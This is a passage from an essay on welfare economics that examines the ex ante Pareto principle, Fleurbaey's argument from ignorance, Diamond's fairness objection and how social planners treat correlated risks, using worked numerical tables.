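The planner doesn't know who will win, but does know that one person will have 4 and the other 0. If Ann and Bob could see how the coin would land, one of them would ask for the sure 1.9. Fleurbaey argues that a planner who follows their unanimous choice respects only their "ignorant preferences", and that informed preferences normally take precedence. If the planner thinks 1.9 each is a better distribution than 4 and 0, choosing the toss would violate statewise dominance, the principle that one option is at least as good as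 another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve develop this argument against the principle in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012). They consider choices in which one option is slightly better in expectation for each person but leaves those who end up worst off much worse off. Their real-world example is a decision about mammograms that the US Preventive Services Task Force faced in 2009.

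This goes further than the familiar worry about people who agree for conflicting reasons, because in Fleurbaey's example Ann and Bob agree about the probabilities. In the familiar case, they might both accept a bet because each expects to win it. Mongin (2017) calls agreement without shared reasons "spurious unanimity" and argues that it has no normative standing.

None of this justifies the square-root planner. The planner in Fleurbaey's example can foresee the final distribution because one person's win is the other's loss. With the common coin, nobody knows whether both people will have 1.1 or both will have nothing, so the planner knows no more than they do. Fleurbaey therefore keeps the Pareto principle for risks that everyone shares equally. As in the discussion of mass death, Fleurbaey's planner values each outcome at the utility level that would be equally good if everyone had it.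 With square roots, that gives 0.55 for the common coin, 0.5 for the sure half and 0.25 for opposite sides, so this planner agrees with the two people both times.

Fleurbaey's planner does care about correlation, and prefers risks to be positively correlated. Suppose a hazard threatens two members of a group of three, each of whom has a 1/2 chance of dying from it, and utility is 1 for being alive and 0 for being dead. Removing the hazard is worth 0.56 if it would kill exactly one of them, 0.50 if their risks are independent, and 0.44 if it would kill both or neither. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is less acceptable than one with a good chance of sparing everybody.

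Someone who thinks the world is indeterministic may reject the argument from ignorance by denying that Ann and Bob are ignorant of anything, since there is no fact yet about how the coin will land. Fleurbaey answers that most practical risks come from ignorance of existing facts, and that even in an indeterministic world, people know more about the final situation once it arrives.

Another reply is that people have a right to take risks and should bear the consequences. Fleurbaey responds that when we hold people responsible for something, we usually leave it out when we evaluate how well off they are. People can be responsible for choosing a gamble, and so for their expected utility, but not for their luck. On this view the planner should disregard expected utility, which is the opposite of what the ex ante Pareto principle requires. The response is less convincing against someone who thinks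 that a planner should not interfere with a bet that both parties want.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle isn't completely defined. Suppose we describe Ann and Bob as "the winner" and "the loser". The loser's prospect from the toss is a certain 0, so the toss isn't better for everyone under that description. If an option has to be better for everyone under every suitable description, the principle no longer favours the toss. The paper considers this "supervaluationist" reading much more promising than the alternative, which it argues is equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. The square-root planner could use the same argument to defend preferring opposite sides to the common coin, but not preferring the sure half to it, because the common coin has no separate winner and loser.

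The most serious difficulty for Fleurbaey arises when only some people take a risk. Here is a version of the paper's example with specific numbers:

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann gambles | Ann 4.01, Bob 2 | Ann 0.01, Bob 2 |
| Nobody gambles | 2 each | 2 each |
| Both share a gamble | 2.99 each | 0.99 each |

Ann's gamble gives her an expected utility of 2.01 and doesn't affect Bob, so it seems better than no gamble. No gamble seems better than the shared gamble, which gives each person an expected utility of 1.99. Ann's gamble should therefore be better than the shared one. But a planner who ranks distributions by adding up the square roots of people's utilities prefers the shared gamble if the coin lands heads (3.46 to 3.42) and if it lands tails (1.99 to 1.51). By statewise dominance, the shared gamble must then be at least as good as Ann's, which contradicts the earlier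 ranking.

Fleurbaey proves that the conflict is general. If a planner accepts dominance and respects the wishes of any group that takes an equal risk while everyone else's utility is certain and unchanged, the planner must maximise a weighted sum of expected utilities. The argument from ignorance is weaker against this version of the Pareto principle, because the members of the group win or lose together. Fleurbaey calls the result "a quite serious challenge" to inequality aversion in general.

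### Diamond's objection concerns fair chances

Peter Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) raises a different objection to Harsanyi's theorem. Giving a prize to Ann produces the same sum of expected utilities as tossing a coin to decide whether she or Bob gets it, but the toss seems fairer, as in Broome's example of the named victim.

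This is an objection to ignoring individual chances. Bob's chance of the prize is zero in one case and one half in the other, so the marginal distributions differ. Rheinberger and Treich separate the two issues by adding a third option, in which a coin decides whether both people get a prize or neither does. The table shows how four planners value the options when a prize is worth 1:

| | Common coin | Opposite sides | Ann always wins |
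| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the square roots of expected utilities | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Expected square root of the total | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey's method, with square roots | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Diamond's objection is about the last two columns, not the first two, which are the ones that concern correlation. The planner in the second row agrees with Diamond but is neutral to correlation. The planners in the last two rows care about correlation but see nothing unfair in giving Ann the prize. Accepting Diamond's objection therefore gives us no reason to care about correlation.

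Equalising chances also has a drawback. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either help the high latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than it is now. If nobody's expected utility falls, the planner in the second row considers the change harmless, despite being certain to judge its result a disaster. Fleurbaey would handle Diamond's example by counting a fair chance as part of each person's utility, which again redescribes the outcomes.

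### Welfare that no choice can change

Harsanyi's argument doesn't carry over easily from people to periods of a life. The ex ante Pareto principle is attractive because people have interests that a planner shouldn't override without good reason, but a year has no interests. If someone accepts a slightly lower chance of happiness in each year to avoid a risk that every year will be bad, they aren't overriding anyone's interests. Much the same is true of a regulator who accepts a higher failure rate at each bank to avoid a general collapse, as long as the regulator cares about banks for the sake of the people who depend on them.

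Another objection applies to time as well as people. As we saw with consumption, taking the square root of a lifetime total makes present choices depend on the past. Suppose someone who evaluates outcomes this way must choose between a sure 1 and equal chances of 2.2 and 0.

| Past welfare | Value of the sure 1 | Value of the gamble | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.742 | Sure 1 |
| 100 | 10.050 | 10.055 | Gamble |

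The choice flips when past welfare passes about 2, although the person can't change the past. The same thing happens if the 100 units belong to people on another continent or to people who died long ago. These are the same totals as in the earlier choice between opposite sides and the common coin. The square-root planner overrules the two people if nobody else exists, but agrees with them if there are 100 units of welfare elsewhere. As the background total grows, the square root gets closer to a straight line over the range that the choice affects, so the planner's aversion to correlation fades. It would almost disappear if the planner counted everyone who has ever lived.

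Multiplicative utility avoids this because a fixed background total multiplies every option's exponential term by the same positive number, which can't change their order. Whatever happened in the past, the sure 1 beats the gamble when a = 1 and loses to it when a = 0.1. The background also cancels out if it is uncertain but independent of the options.

A planner who cares about correlation can't ignore everyone whose own prospects are unaffected by a choice, because their outcomes may be correlated with those of the people it affects. Fleurbaey and Zuber show why. Suppose Bob wins a prize on tails, and an egalitarian planner would like Ann to win on tails too, so that they end up equal. Bob's own prospects are the same whichever side Ann bets on. If the planner had to ignore Bob for that reason, the planner would also have to prefer tails for Ann when Bob wins on heads, even though the two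 would then end up unequal. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a weaker condition, "independence of the utilities of the sure", which requires the planner to ignore unaffected people only when their utility is certain.

Violating even this weaker condition may be a fault. Fleurbaey and Zuber illustrate the problem with Robinson, who wants to climb a tree while Friday is on the other side of the island, and a planner who maximises the expected utility of whoever turns out to be worst off. The planner accepts the climb if Robinson will be better off than Friday even after a fall, or worse off than Friday even without one, but opposes it if a fall would take him from above Friday to below. It seems odd that the verdict on Robinson's climb should depend on how well off Friday is.

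The condition also has a practical advantage. Weirich explains that if the future is separable from the past, a decision-maker can compare options by their futures alone, without evaluating whole worlds. But this shortcut is justified only if the ranking of futures agrees with the ranking of worlds, and convenience doesn't show that it does. To illustrate how rankings of parts and wholes can differ, Weirich notes that less pepper may taste better than more on its own, while more tastes better on a salad.

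Fleurbaey doubts that dependence on the past is always a fault. Under some of the paper's criteria, future generations may take any risk that is sure to leave them better off than their ancestors. The dead affect the evaluation only if bad luck could leave future people worse off than past ones. Fleurbaey compares the resulting caution to principles of sustainability. A planner could leave out the dead, but the evaluation would then depend on when it was made. Fleurbaey expects this to cause little inconsistency in practice, since few decisions affect only future generations.

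These defences work better for some kinds of dependence than for others. Someone who has had many good years might reasonably take more risks with the next one than someone who has had none, since the good years and the risky one belong to the same person. It is much harder to see why two strangers should be free to take a shared risk only if enough people lived well in ancient times. The sustainability argument doesn't help the square-root planner, who considers only the total and not whether anyone is worse off than their ancestors.

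### Which principle should go?

As long as people agree on the probabilities and each person maximises the expected value of their own utility, the full ex ante Pareto principle makes society neutral to correlation between them. This holds even if the planner gives up expected utility, because step 1 of the proof of Harsanyi's theorem used only the individuals' expected utilities.

Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, go further and don't assume that anyone maximises expected utility. They represent an option as a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible state of the world. Each cell gives one person's utility in one state. Besides continuity and a rich enough set of options, they assume that

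- if two options differ in only one person's row, society agrees with that person's ranking of the rows (a form of ex ante Pareto),
- if two options differ in only one state's column, society follows its ranking of the outcomes in that state (a form of statewise dominance),
- society ranks the outcomes in the same way in every state, and
- raising the number in any cell is an improvement.

Since society can judge each row and each column separately, and rows and columns overlap, it can judge any set of cells separately. Its ranking must then be represented by a sum with one term for each cell. Because society ranks outcomes the same way in every state, each person's terms differ between states only by a weight, which acts as the state's probability. Everyone therefore maximises expected utility with the same probabilities, and society maximises a weighted sum of those expected utilities.

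Mongin and Pivato suggest that letting society's ranking of outcomes vary between states might avoid conflicts between the principles. But even then, the ranking is represented by a sum with one term for each person in each state. What Ann gets in a state adds the same amount whatever Bob gets there, so the sum can't represent a concern for whether they do well or badly together. Mongin and Pivato describe their result as ambivalent because it either characterises the right way to rank options or shows that the conditions are too strong.

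A planner who cares about correlation between people must therefore give up part of the ex ante Pareto principle. One natural compromise is to respect each person's choice among risks that affect nobody else, when everyone else's utility is certain. For two people whom the planner treats alike, social utility must then be a straight line in each person's utility, so apart from a constant it has the form

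c(u1 + u2) + ku1u2.

The planner is correlation-averse if k is negative. But for a given total, the product u1u2 is largest when the two people are equal, so a negative k also makes the planner prefer inequality. With c = 1 and k = −0.1, for example, giving each person 1 for certain is worth 1.9, while giving one person 2 for certain and the other nothing is worth 2. If k is positive, the planner prefers both equality and correlation. No value of k makes the planner averse to both inequality and correlation, a conflict similar to Keeney's between equal risks and catastrophe aversion. A planner who dislikes both has to overrule individuals even about risks that affect only themselves.

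Fleurbaey and Zuber instead keep the Pareto principle for sure outcomes and for risks that everyone shares equally. They add statewise dominance, equal treatment, continuity and independence of the utilities of the sure. Only average utility and a multiplicative form satisfy all these conditions. The proof is closely related to the one for multiplicative utility. Requiring that transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one count as improvements rules out average utility and every correlation-averse version of the multiplicative form.

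The geometric mean of people's utilities is one of the functions that meet these conditions. If utilities can be any positive number, none of the others is more averse to inequality. A function that meets the conditions can be more averse to inequality than minimising the sum of 1/u only if the highest possible utility is less than twice the lowest. Because the geometric mean depends on the number of people, a planner who uses it must know how many people have ever lived, but not how well they lived.

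The next table compares seven planners for two people with positive utilities:

| | Attitude to correlation | Respects a risk both people share | Respects a risk one person takes alone | Satisfies dominance | Ignores unaffected people whose utility is certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of expected utilities | Neutral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of the square roots of expected utilities | Neutral | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
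| Expected square root of the total | Averse | No | No | Yes | No |
| Multiplicative utility over the total, a above zero | Averse | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| u1 + u2 − 0.1u1u2, utilities below 10 | Averse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fleurbaey's method, with square roots | Seeking | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Geometric mean | Seeking | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All three correlation-averse planners overrule people who want to share a risk. Any correlation-averse planner must do this if they maximise expected utility and agree that a sure 1 for one person and nothing for the other is no better than a sure half each. Such a planner values opposite sides at no more than the sure half. If the planner also respected people's preferences about shared risks, a common coin with a prize of 1 would be exactly as good as the sure half, and so at least as good as opposite sides, which contradicts correlation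 aversion.

*Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2025) lists three ways to reconcile fairness with social choices under risk. A planner can drop ex ante Pareto, drop expected utility for society, or use people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to compare how well off they are even when there is no risk. The last option preserves a version of ex ante Pareto, but it makes a person's attitude to gambles part of the measure of their welfare. Two people with identical lives could then count as differently well off just because one is more cautious.
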